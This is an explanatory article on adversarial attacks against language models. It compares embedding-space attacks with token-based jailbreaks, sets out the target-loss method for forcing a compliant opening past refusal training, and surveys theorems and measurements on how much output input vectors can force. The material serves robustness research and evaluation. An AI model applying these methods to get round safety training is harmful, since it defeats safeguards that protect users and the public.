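# Embedding-space attacks and discrete-token attacks on language models: how large the gap is and what it means

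## How text becomes vectors, and the two places to attack a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment on a fixed list comes next. It writes an answer by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation works on numbers, so software first converts the text into lists of numbers called vectors. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test that training by optimisation, either searching for text that brings out the forbidden answer or adjusting the vectors directly. Adjusting the vectors succeeds far more often, but researchers disagree about what that means for a model that outsiders can reach only by typing.

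### From a string to a list of probabilities

Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs the phrase "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her" through GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model. A tokenizer first splits the string into tokens, the fixed pieces of text that the model reads and writes, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary, and its size is V. GPT-2 has V = 50,257, and the phrase becomes ten token numbers, beginning 14862, 318, 616. The words "is" (318) and "my" (616) each appear twice with the same number, and the comma has its own number. A single word can also become several tokens. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a newer tokenizer turns "tiktoken is great!" into six numbers, three of them for the first word.

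Token numbers are only labels (token 616 is not twice token 308), so each one becomes a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 in the chosen token's position and 0s everywhere else. Stacking the ten one-hot vectors gives a matrix X with 10 rows and 50,257 columns. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) states the condition that every entry is 0 or 1 and each row sums to 1.

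The model also stores an embedding matrix E, a table with one row per token in its vocabulary. Each row holds d numbers, the token's embedding, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives d = 768 for GPT-2. Multiplying X by E copies out the row for each token in the text, because the single 1 in each row of X selects one row of E and the zeros cancel the rest. The result is a table of 10 rows and 768 columns. In practice, software looks the rows up directly, which gives the same result. E contains about 38.6 million of GPT-2's 124.4 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

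Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors. The network's layers transform the table and produce a new vector of 768 numbers for the last position. The model then scores each of the 50,257 tokens by taking the dot product of this vector with that token's row of 768 numbers, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In GPT-2 these output rows are the same numbers as E, which Calvin University demonstrates in code and calls "tied weights". Finally, the model exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives each token's probability of following "her".

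The lookup guarantees that every input row is one of the 50,257 rows of E. No later layer checks this, so the model will compute valid probabilities from any list of 768 numbers. An attacker can therefore interfere before the lookup, by choosing tokens, or after it, by choosing vectors.

### Refusals, the target loss and the success rate

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual safety training, in which developers fine-tune a model on instructions with suitable answers, then adjust it further towards outputs that human raters prefer. The model then typically responds to objectionable requests with a short apology that declines to help, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) calls a refusal message. Researchers who study attacks call such a model "aligned", a much narrower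 use of the word than elsewhere.

Most of these attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model and all its parameters. An attacker with black-box access can at most send queries and see the outputs. White-box access matters because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would change the output.

Gradients need a number to push on, and "harm" is not a number. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, settled on one that most later work adopted. The attacker writes down an opening for the answer, a phrase that agrees to the request, and computes how unlikely the model finds it:

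target loss = −log p(opening | prompt)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the opening has four tokens and each has probability 0.5, the product is 0.0625 and the loss is about 2.8. If each probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.4.

These attacks target only the opening of a compliant answer because a complete harmful answer would prescribe one wording where many would do, and it would fit only one request. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues add that a short opening can be scored in one pass through the model, whereas judging a long free-form answer means generating it token by token and then working back through every step. Targeting the opening relies on a pattern that both they and Zou and colleagues report: a model that has begun to comply usually continues. A single-word target would be too short,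 at least for text attacks. Zou and colleagues point out that added text telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless would also make a friendly first word more likely, so their target repeats the request.

The target loss is still a stand-in for the real goal, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a "toy" objective in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. There is some evidence that it tracks the real goal. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that one attacked model, Llama 2, gave more toxic answers when the attack had reached a lower loss. However, their toxicity classifier recognises only explicit language, so the result covers only one kind of harm.

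Papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. This rate depends heavily on the judge. Early work counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which wrongly included nonsense and missed harmful answers that contained an apology. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues instead searched for toxic words, and found a few cases where the model produced the toxic phrase and then retracted it as a joke. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues object that these judges don't match human judgement, that many set-ups still count any non-refusal as a success, and that the judges can themselves be attacked.

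The number of tries matters as much, so two papers can report quite different success rates for much the same weakness. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked each model with 727 different prompts per harmful request. They recorded a success if two separate classifiers agreed that any one of the responses was harmful. Schwinn and colleagues report that testing the model repeatedly during the optimisation, instead of stopping at the first compliant opening, raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%.

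### One loss, two searches

Suppose that the attacker controls n positions in the prompt and that the rest stays fixed: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the markers that separate the turns of a chat. Write L(Z) for the target loss when those n positions carry the rows of a matrix Z. For a sequence x of n tokens, write E[x] for the n rows of the embedding matrix that belong to them. The two attacks are then:

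token attack: minimise L(E[x]) over all x in {1, …, V}ⁿ

embedding attack: minimise L(Z) over all real n × d matrices Z

Token attacks and embedding attacks lower the same loss in the same model, but they search different sets of inputs. A token attack chooses from a finite set of token sequences, roughly 10⁹⁴ for 20 positions in GPT-2. An embedding attack searches a continuous space, where it can follow the gradient at every step.

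The lowest loss in the embedding attack is never higher than the lowest loss in the token attack. Let x* be the best token sequence. Its embeddings E[x*] form a real n × d matrix, so the embedding attack can use them too and do at least as well. (The embedding attack may approach its lowest loss without reaching it, but the inequality still holds.) The same argument applies to any score computed from the model's output, including a judge's verdict, because the model processes the embeddings in the same way whether they come from the lookup or from an attacker.

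The inequality implies that if no vectors at those positions bring the loss below some level, then no tokens there do either. But if some vectors succeed, that doesn't show that any tokens would. For example, take the case of one position, d = 1 and a loss of (z − 1)². If the vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings −1, 0 and 3, their losses are 4, 1 and 4, so the best a token attack can do is 1, while the embedding attack picks z = 1 and gets 0. Adding a fourth token with embedding 1 lets the token attack reach 0 too. The embedding attack gets 0 with either vocabulary, so its result doesn't show whether a token attack can also reach 0.

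Even the safe inference, from a failed embedding attack to the failure of token attacks, is uncertain, because the inequality is about true minima and experiments report only what the optimiser found. An embedding attack that fails may have stalled, used a badly chosen step size, or met a defence that spoils the gradients without removing the vulnerable inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the years when the field worked mainly on image classifiers, calls this last problem gradient masking and notes that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute. The loss an embedding attack finds and the true token minimum are both at or above the true embedding minimum, but either could be lower than the other. A measured embedding failure is therefore decent evidence about tokens, and better evidence the harder somebody tried,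 but not proof.

The inequality also compares attacks that use the same n positions, but a token attacker may use more. The embedding attacks in *Soft Prompt Threats* add 1 to 20 vectors after an unchanged request, while a person writing a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) may rewrite the whole request and continue for pages. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found that giving one token attack on GPT-2 ten times as many positions raised its pass rate from 11.1% to 30.6% on problems with a known solution. Withstanding 20 freely chosen vectors therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand 2,000 ordinary words.

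Researchers perturbed embeddings before they used the technique against chat models. *Baseline Defenses* mentions a 2019 training method that did so to improve performance. In the middle of 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked models that accept pictures, which an encoder turns into vectors that need not match any token. Because those attacks succeeded, they conjectured that better optimisation would also find text that works. The embedding attack on an aligned chat model dates from October 2023, when Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) described it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. They passed a prompt through the tokenizer and the embedding layer as usual, then moved all the attacked vectors at once by gradient descent, with no limit on distance. The resulting vectors, they write, "do not correspond to words". Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version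 of Llama 2, they obtained the compliant opening every time, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model, but no judge assessed the answers that followed.

### Security and measurement

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask evaluators to say first why they are attacking a model, because the reason determines which attacks count. One reason is security. A spam filter faces people who want to get past it, and a fair test gives the attacker the powers those people have. Another is to learn the worst that a system can do, whether or not anyone is trying to bring it about. Their example is a self-driving car. Random testing is poor at this: if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an optimiser looks for the fault on purpose. (They list a third reason, comparing machines with people, which plays little part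 here.)

The security risk depends on who can supply vectors to the system. Schwinn and colleagues considered models with published weights, which anyone can run on their own hardware with any input vectors they choose. Embedding-space attacks are impossible through an interface that accepts only text, which is why Beyer and colleagues call them "impractical for real-world attacks."

Beyer and colleagues still use embedding attacks to measure robustness. An embedding attack took them about 5 seconds per request, against 1,731 seconds for their full set of text attacks. Text attacks are slower and also measure robustness poorly. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box attacks in earlier robustness research could generally break any undefended model completely, so a model that survived one was probably more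 robust. Automated attacks on language models typically succeed well under 100% of the time even when there is no defence, so a low success rate may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Rando and colleagues describe the search over tokens as close to random search, and say that the best attacks now often come from human experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model before release to find its faults, still regularly misses failures.

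Testing with an attacker stronger than real ones is a reasonable answer to this if the evaluator wants an upper bound. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) takes the same approach with attacks that modify the model itself, and finds that fine-tuning gives conservative estimates of the worst that input attacks achieve. That ordering is an empirical observation, whereas for embedding attacks the ordering of the true minima is a theorem, subject to the two provisos about optimisers and positions.

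Applying habits from image research to embedding attacks can be misleading. The standard image test allows the attacker only tiny changes to the pixels, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers as well. That is sound, because a real attacker could submit a slightly altered picture and can do more besides. An embedding attacker, however, has more freedom than a real attacker who can only type text. So the informative result is failure in the image test but survival in the embedding test.

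The same 2019 guide says that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be useful research but does not break the defence. If a developer claims only that typed text will not get harmful answers out of a hosted model, an attack that uses vectors does not refute the claim. But if the developer makes the same claim after publishing the weights, the threat model leaves out an attack that users can carry out, because they can feed vectors to the model directly.

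## Proofs about which outputs input vectors can force

An attacker who can choose any input vectors can always do at least as well as one limited to tokens, and how much better is partly a mathematical question. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that someone who sets every input vector can make the last layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, produce any vectors at all, whatever training did to the parameters. The usual attacks on chat models don't meet the conditions of this proof.

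### Surjective functions, and "almost always"

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Over the real numbers, x³ is surjective and x² is not, since no real number squares to −1. The function here is the network, which maps the input vectors to the vectors that the last layer computes, one per position. The model then turns those vectors into token scores.

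Surjectivity concerns the computation before any random choice of tokens, specifically whether some input makes a chosen output appear every time. This differs from whether a model could ever write a given text. Every token gets a probability above zero, so sampling from those probabilities could in principle produce anything. Whether an input can force the output matters most under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token.

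Some layers have degenerate settings. For example, an attention layer, which lets each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, outputs only zeros if one of its weight matrices is zero. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore ask whether a design is surjective "almost always", meaning for all parameters except a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume in the space of parameters, just as a line has no area in a plane. (Their definition also allows a measure-zero set of outputs that no input produces.) Training starts from random numbers and involves further randomness, so they consider it exceedingly unlikely that a trained model would be one of the exceptions. Outside those exceptions, surjectivity holds regardless of the data, the training method or any safety training.

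### The proof for one layer

Most current transformers normalise the input of each layer, apply the layer's function f, and add the original input back:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Adding x back is called a residual connection. LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, rescales the vector to length √d, then multiplies each entry by a trained number and adds another. The multipliers form a vector γ, and the added numbers form a vector β. By Theorem 3.1 in the paper, g is surjective whenever f is continuous. In the argument below, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

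1. However long x is, LN(x) is never longer than √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖, so all normalised inputs lie in one ball of finite size.
2. A continuous function on such a ball has a largest value. So there is a number M with ‖f(LN(x))‖ ≤ M for every x.
3. Choose any target output y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M. So F sends every point of the ball of radius R = M + ‖y‖ + 1 to a point in the same ball.
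4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a closed ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. So some x satisfies F(x) = x.
5. Written out, x = y − f(LN(x)), and therefore f(LN(x)) + x = y. The layer outputs y for this x.

As a one-dimensional example of what the residual connection does, let g(x) = x + 3cos(x) and let the target be 10. We need an x that satisfies x = 10 − 3cos(x). The right-hand side always lies between 7 and 13, so it must equal x somewhere in that range, and it does near x = 10.74. Without the added x, the function would be 3cos(x), which never exceeds 3. The residual connection passes inputs of any size through unchanged, and the rest of the layer can shift them by at most M, so the input that produces y lies within M of y.

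The proof uses only two properties of layer normalisation, that it is continuous and that its output is bounded, so it also covers alternatives such as RMSNorm. (The formula breaks down for a vector whose entries are all equal, but real implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which repairs it.)

### From one layer to a whole transformer

For a text of n positions, Jiang and Haghtalab join the n vectors into one list of nd numbers and repeat the argument. Stacking layers preserves surjectivity, because if the top layer can produce y from some input z, and the layer below can produce z from some x, the two together produce y from x. A block of a GPT-style transformer consists of an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately, both wrapped in the form g. Hence any stack of such blocks is surjective (Corollary 4.1).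 The corollary includes the qualifier "almost always", although Theorem 3.1 has no exceptions when f is continuous.

Without the wrapping, the result no longer holds in general. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of its (transformed) input vectors. To get a very long output at the second position while the first output stays moderate, an attacker has to lengthen the second input. But for a set of parameters with positive volume, lengthening that input shrinks its weight in the average faster than the vector grows, so the output stays bounded. The result can also fail for an MLP with one hidden layer and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the weights leading to the first output entry are positive, that entry can never fall below a fixed constant. These theorems show that the parameters for which the result fails have positive volume, but they don't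 show that it fails for every attention layer or MLP without the wrapping.

A typical language model also normalises once more after the last block. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that this normalisation puts the final vectors on a sphere, which the scoring step stretches into an ellipse. So even an attacker who controls every input vector can't force an arbitrary list of token scores.

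Forcing one particular token to rank first is a weaker requirement. Jiang and Haghtalab show that it is possible when the dot product of the token's output row with itself exceeds that row's dot product with every other row, because a long enough final vector in the row's direction brings the token's probability as close to 1 as desired. If a final normalisation limits the vector's length, the token still ranks first, which is enough for greedy decoding. Suppose d = 1 and three tokens have the output rows 1, 2 and 3. If the final vector is the number b, their scores are b, 2b and 3b. The token with row 3 meets the condition and ranks first for any positive b. The token with row 2 never ranks first, because a positive b favours row 3 and a negative b favours row 1. The token with row 1 fails the condition yet ranks first for every negative b, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.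 Tokens that can never rank first are possible in theory but rare in real systems, according to *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), which tested machine-translation models and found that infrequent tokens were the most likely to be affected.

### A newspaper sentence from GPT-2

The structure of the proof suggests a way to find input vectors that make the final layer decode to a chosen text, and Jiang and Haghtalab tried it on GPT-2. The output at each position depends only on the inputs up to that position, so they worked from left to right. They adjusted the first input vector by gradient descent until the first output matched its target, froze it, and then moved to the second. They tested 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2's training, and 25 strings of random vocabulary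 words. The procedure succeeded on all 45 and took about 10 seconds per token.

The results don't show that GPT-2 knew anything about the news in 2025. The experimenters needed the sentence before they could set the targets, and they gave every output token its own free input vector. They produced random words just as reliably. In effect, they encoded the text in the input vectors and the network reproduced it. They conclude that in copyright disputes, a model's verbatim output is weak evidence that it trained on a protected text if somebody chose the input freely.

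Attacks on chat models, by contrast, force only a short opening and leave the rest of the answer to the model. That part can therefore contain information the attacker lacked, but separate experiments are needed to test whether it is correct.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the embeddings directly, which Jiang and Haghtalab note is "unlike typical LLM deployments". It also assumes control of every embedding, so it doesn't cover most embedding attacks in the literature. In an appendix, they prove that a transformer's output at any position lies within a fixed distance C of the input vector at that position, whatever the other positions contain. In a chat model, the last position before the answer usually holds a marker that the attacker can't change. The output there stays within C of the marker's vector, so it can't take every value. C adds up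 bounds from every block and may be large, so the possible outputs may well include vectors that lead to a compliant answer. Even so, the success of the 1 to 20 added vectors in *Soft Prompt Threats* is an experimental finding and doesn't follow from surjectivity.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) proves a related limit for a single attention layer in which k positions are free and the others are fixed. Part of what the fixed positions add to the output points away from the target. The free positions have to cancel this part, but they can cancel at most an amount proportional to k. If the part is larger than that, no choice of the k vectors reaches the target. The proof assumes a cap on the vectors' length but not that they belong to real tokens, so the limit also applies to embedding attacks.

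Text generation adds a further obstacle, because after the prompt the model's inputs are its own outputs. In the simplest case, covered by Theorem B.3, the transformer computes a vector b₁ from the prompt, takes b₁ as its next input, and computes b₂. Since b₂ lies within C of b₁, no prompt of any length, even one made of free vectors, gives b₁ = 0 followed by a b₂ longer than C. So the map from prompts to generated sequences is never surjective. Real models feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead of the raw vector, so the theorem doesn't identify any text that an attacker can't obtain. Jiang and Haghtalab call the limit "arguably reassuring". They also study a robot controller that takes its own earlier actions as input but receives a fresh observation before each new action, and they prove that almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations. The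 results differ because a language model gets no new input from the attacker between generated tokens.

Brouwer's theorem also guarantees that a solution exists without giving a way to find it. The GPT-2 procedure worked, but it relies on gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find a solution. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that the search may be intractable in the worst case, but add that this gives defenders little reassurance, since an attacker needs to succeed only on some instances.

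They take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training is not a sufficient defence on its own. The theorem supports this only for an attacker who sets every input vector. It also holds for a network with random parameters, and even the function that returns its input unchanged is surjective. The theorem therefore can't be used to rank two models by robustness or to explain why the same attack succeeds more often against one than the other.

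### Token prompts reach separate points

Each token prompt gives one final vector, so the prompts of a given length reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. These points are also sparse. GPT-2 has roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, but its vectors have 768 entries, and covering every combination of high and low entries would take 2⁷⁶⁸ points, or about 10²³¹.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the map from prompts to final vectors is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors. For any two different prompts, they consider the squared distance between the final vectors as a function of the parameters. If the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that covers common activation functions such as GELU but not ReLU, this distance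 is zero either for all parameters or only on a set of measure zero. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters that separate the two prompts. Random initial parameters therefore separate the prompts with probability one. Gradient descent preserves this property because a training step doesn't move a set of parameters with positive volume into the measure-zero set where the vectors coincide.

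A developer could still create a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer stores each vector in a fixed number of bits, so some prompts must collide once prompts are long enough for the possible prompts to outnumber the storable vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions at practical lengths. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts in each of several models and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They also used this separation to recover prompts from the hidden vectors at every position. Their algorithm tries tokens one position at a time until the vector matches, and it recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 exactly.

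This is compatible with surjectivity because the two results concern different sets of inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer is not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, since several of its operations map different vectors to the same result. But it is invertible in practice when the inputs are restricted to real tokens.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) use the injectivity result to study whether a prompt can reproduce the effect of steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations (the vectors passing between layers) to change its behaviour. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered state. Someone can choose the vector to create a match at one position, but the match almost surely fails at the next. In three small models, the recovery algorithm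 failed on the steered states at the first token. Embedding attacks change the input instead of the middle layers, but the same counting argument applies, because nothing makes an optimiser that moves freely through a continuous space stop exactly on one of the points that prompts reach.

### Why an exact match may not matter

Mishra and colleagues infer that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour. This is too strong, because a prompt can produce the same behaviour as an internal state that no prompt can reach. Adding a billionth to one entry of an ordinary prompt's final vector almost surely gives a vector that no prompt produces exactly, yet the top token stays the same unless two tokens were already nearly tied. One of their own experiments also supports this objection. When they placed up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request, the success rate rose while the internal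 states moved further from the steered ones, so text got past the refusal by a different route. They leave for future work how close prompts can come to steered states.

Greedy decoding always picks the top-scoring token, so it divides the space of final vectors into regions, one for each token that can win, and every vector inside a region gives the same token. In the example with output rows 1, 2 and 3, suppose an embedding attack drives the final number b to 5, while the only available prompts give −3.1, −0.4 and 0.7. Since 5 and 0.7 are both positive, greedy decoding picks the token with row 3 in both cases. That token's probability is 0.99 at b = 5 and 0.57 at b = 0.7, which gives a target loss of 0.007 for the embedding attack and 0.56 for the prompt. If the software sampled from these probabilities instead, the prompt would fail to produce that token about 43% of the time.

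To force an opening of several tokens, the input vectors must make the desired token score highest at every step, and each further token narrows the set of inputs that work. Scores change continuously with the input, so if some vectors produce the opening without a tie, all vectors close enough to them also produce it, and the set therefore has volume. Whether a real token sequence falls inside the set depends on the model, and none of these theorems determines it for a trained model.

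Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, so 10-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,257 of GPT-2's possible 11-token outputs. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this counting limit for the loss, showing that every transformer has some answers that no prompt much shorter than the answer can elicit. They also show that a short prompt's influence fades over a long answer, so the average loss per token hardly changes. Neither result protects a model much, because an attacker doesn't need one exact long answer, and the prompt has the most influence over the first few tokens. The counting argument also doesn't identify the unreachable answers, which may be harmless or nonsense.

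Yu and colleagues contrast their limits with earlier proofs that soft prompts, which are free vectors, can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset. They caution that the settings are quite different because the soft-prompt proofs allow changes to the embedding layer. The contrast is therefore not a like-for-like measure of the gap between vectors and tokens, and measuring that gap requires experiments on the same model.

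Bhargava and colleagues measured how often a short prompt can force a single next token in real models. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's top choice. They tested three models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 40 billion, and did not consider refusals. They found such a prompt more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the text, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model itself ranked highest. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, they succeeded only 46% of the time with one of the 7-billion-parameter models, though prompts of 4 tokens or fewer made even some of the least likely tokens the top choice.

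These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't show that no prompt exists. That model, Falcon-7B, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of length 10, far too many to check. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some prompt of limited length makes a given transformer produce a given answer under greedy decoding is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses transformers built to encode a hard logic puzzle, so it covers only the worst case and doesn't show how hard the search is in models people actually use.

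## Measurements of how much control a vector gives compared with a token

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (December 2023), Stanislav Fort measured how much output an attacker can force with a given amount of control over the input. He hypothesized that models are vulnerable because attackers usually control far more bits of input than they need to force in the output. An image classifier, for example, reads hundreds of thousands of pixel values and returns one label from a short list. A language model's output can be any length, so Fort could keep lengthening the target until the attack failed.

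### Bits in and bits out

A choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits. Choosing a vector of d numbers stored at p bits each carries dp bits, or 8,192 bits for d = 512 and p = 16.

Fort's law is:

t_max = κ f a / n, where κ = d p / (χ log₂ V)

Here t_max is the length, in tokens, of the longest exact string that the attack can force. The variable a is the number of token positions whose vectors the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of entries the attacker may change in each vector. The same perturbation has to work on n texts, each with its own target string. The multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled position can force. Fort's attack resistance, χ, is the number of input bits the attacker must control to force one output bit.

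The attacker controls f·a·d·p input bits and forces n·t·log₂ V output bits. Setting the ratio of input bits to output bits equal to χ and solving for t gives the law.

If an attack can force every possible target, χ must be at least 1, because with one text to control there are 2^(fadp) possible perturbations and each gives one answer under greedy decoding. This count doesn't determine how far χ is above 1 in a real model, or whether χ is similar across models.

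### Fort's results for vectors

Fort tested models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Most came from Pythia, a family of open models, and none had safety training. He kept the parameters fixed and used gradient descent to change the activations of the first *a* tokens of a text so that the model would continue with an exact string chosen in advance.

The longest string the attack could force grew in proportion to the number of positions whose activations it controlled, and in some cases reached about 1,000 tokens. Each controlled position forced about 24 tokens in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and roughly 119 to 128 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

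He summarises χ as lying between about 16 and 25, but this range describes only the Pythia models, whose values run from 15.0 to 25.0. χ is higher for the other three models, at 26.8 for Phi-1.5, 28.9 for a model trained on simple children's stories, and 49.0 for Phi-1. It therefore varies about threefold across all the models he tested, which is a small range given that the largest model has about 85 times as many parameters as the smallest.

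The paper gives the number of possible activation values for one token as 2²⁰⁴⁸, but 512 entries of 16 bits each give 2⁸¹⁹². The mistake doesn't affect the published χ for the 70M model, because 8,192 / (24 × 15.6) is about 22, and Fort reports 21.7.

### The same model attacked with tokens

Fort also attacked the 70M model by replacing input tokens, using a greedy search that makes the best replacement it finds at each step. Forcing one output token took 11.7 replaced tokens on average, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. The two- and four-token targets each took a little over 8 replaced tokens per output token.

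Eight tokens carry 8 × 15.6 bits, or about 125. The activation attack used 1/24 of 8,192 bits, or about 341. So the token attack needed fewer bits for the same result, but used about 200 times as many positions.

Fort's table of results gives χ = 8.3 for token attacks and 21.7 for activation attacks. These differ by a factor of 2.6, although he writes in his introduction that the two kinds of attack agree within a factor of 2. They do for the single-token target, where 11.7 tokens carry about 183 bits and the ratio is 1.9.

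The roughly 200-fold difference in positions comes from two factors. One position carries about 525 times as many bits when the attacker chooses its vector freely as when the attacker chooses a token, but each of the vector's bits is about 2.6 times less effective than a token's, and 525 / 2.6 is about 200. On these numbers, tokens are the weaker attack because they carry so few bits, even though each bit is, if anything, more effective.

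The 2.6 is less certain than the 525. Both attacks are searches that may miss better solutions, so both values of χ are upper estimates. The value for activations also depends on counting all 16 bits of every entry. If only 8 of them mattered in practice, it would be about 11, nearly equal to the value for tokens.

The gap in capacity widens as models get larger, because d grows much faster than log₂ V. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has V = 32,000 and d = 4,096, so twenty tokens carry about 299 bits, whereas twenty free vectors have 81,920 coordinates, or about 1.3 million bits at 16 bits each. At the rates Fort found in the 70M model, an attacker could force only two or three arbitrary output tokens by choosing the twenty tokens, and about 4,000 by choosing the vectors. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because Llama 2 is 100 times the size of that model.

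### Larger models and stricter tests

Later researchers have repeated the vector half of the experiment on larger models, mostly to compress text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one free vector before a text and optimised it until the model predicted the text from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector was enough for the model to predict 1,568 tokens from books, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

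A vector could encode about twice as many tokens of book text as of random words, but the information it supplied was nearly equal in bits. Kuratov and colleagues measured information gain, which is how far the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, and found 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words. A language model can already guess much of an ordinary sentence, so the vector has to supply only the rest.

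Their criterion was lenient. They required 99% of tokens to be right under teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, even after a mistake. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide a failure to reproduce the text. In three Llama models trained to about 99% accuracy, the errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens. When the models had to continue from their own output, they went wrong immediately and reproduced less than 1% of the text.

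Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the target text one token at a time, adding each new token only after the model reproduced everything so far exactly. With this method, a single vector made Llama 3.1 8B reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens of book text, and Pythia-1.4B an average of 430.

Dividing the 16d bits in a vector by the information gain gives a number comparable to Fort's χ:

| Model | Study | Target | Tokens forced by one vector | Input bits per output bit |
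|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Fort | random tokens | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Fort | random tokens | 119–128 | 16–18 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Kuratov and colleagues | random words | 139 | 30 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Tarasov and colleagues | books | 430 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kuratov and colleagues | random words | 792 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tarasov and colleagues | books | 1,438 | 15 |

The number of tokens varies 60-fold and the last column only about twofold, so Fort's idea that controlling one output bit takes a roughly constant number of input bits still holds for a model more than 100 times larger than his smallest Pythia. But this ratio partly reflects the optimiser. Tarasov and colleagues rewrote the vector as e = Wz + b, where z is a short list of numbers, and optimised W, z and b together. Because b can take any value, e can still be any vector. Yet the number of tokens forced in Gemma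 3 4B rose from 213 to 697. So 213 was not the model's limit, and 697 may not be either.

Larger models don't always let a vector encode more tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector could encode only 128 tokens of book text for Pythia-2.8B, compared with 160 for the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the linear growth. It assumes that a model can't distinguish inputs closer together than some ε and that every entry of its vectors stays below some size r. Then m vectors of dimension d can take at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable values, while a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵗ strings of t tokens. Once t exceeds m·d·log(1 + 2r/ε)/log V, some strings are out of reach, and the reachable share shrinks exponentially as t grows. This makes Fort's count a proven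 upper bound under the paper's assumptions.

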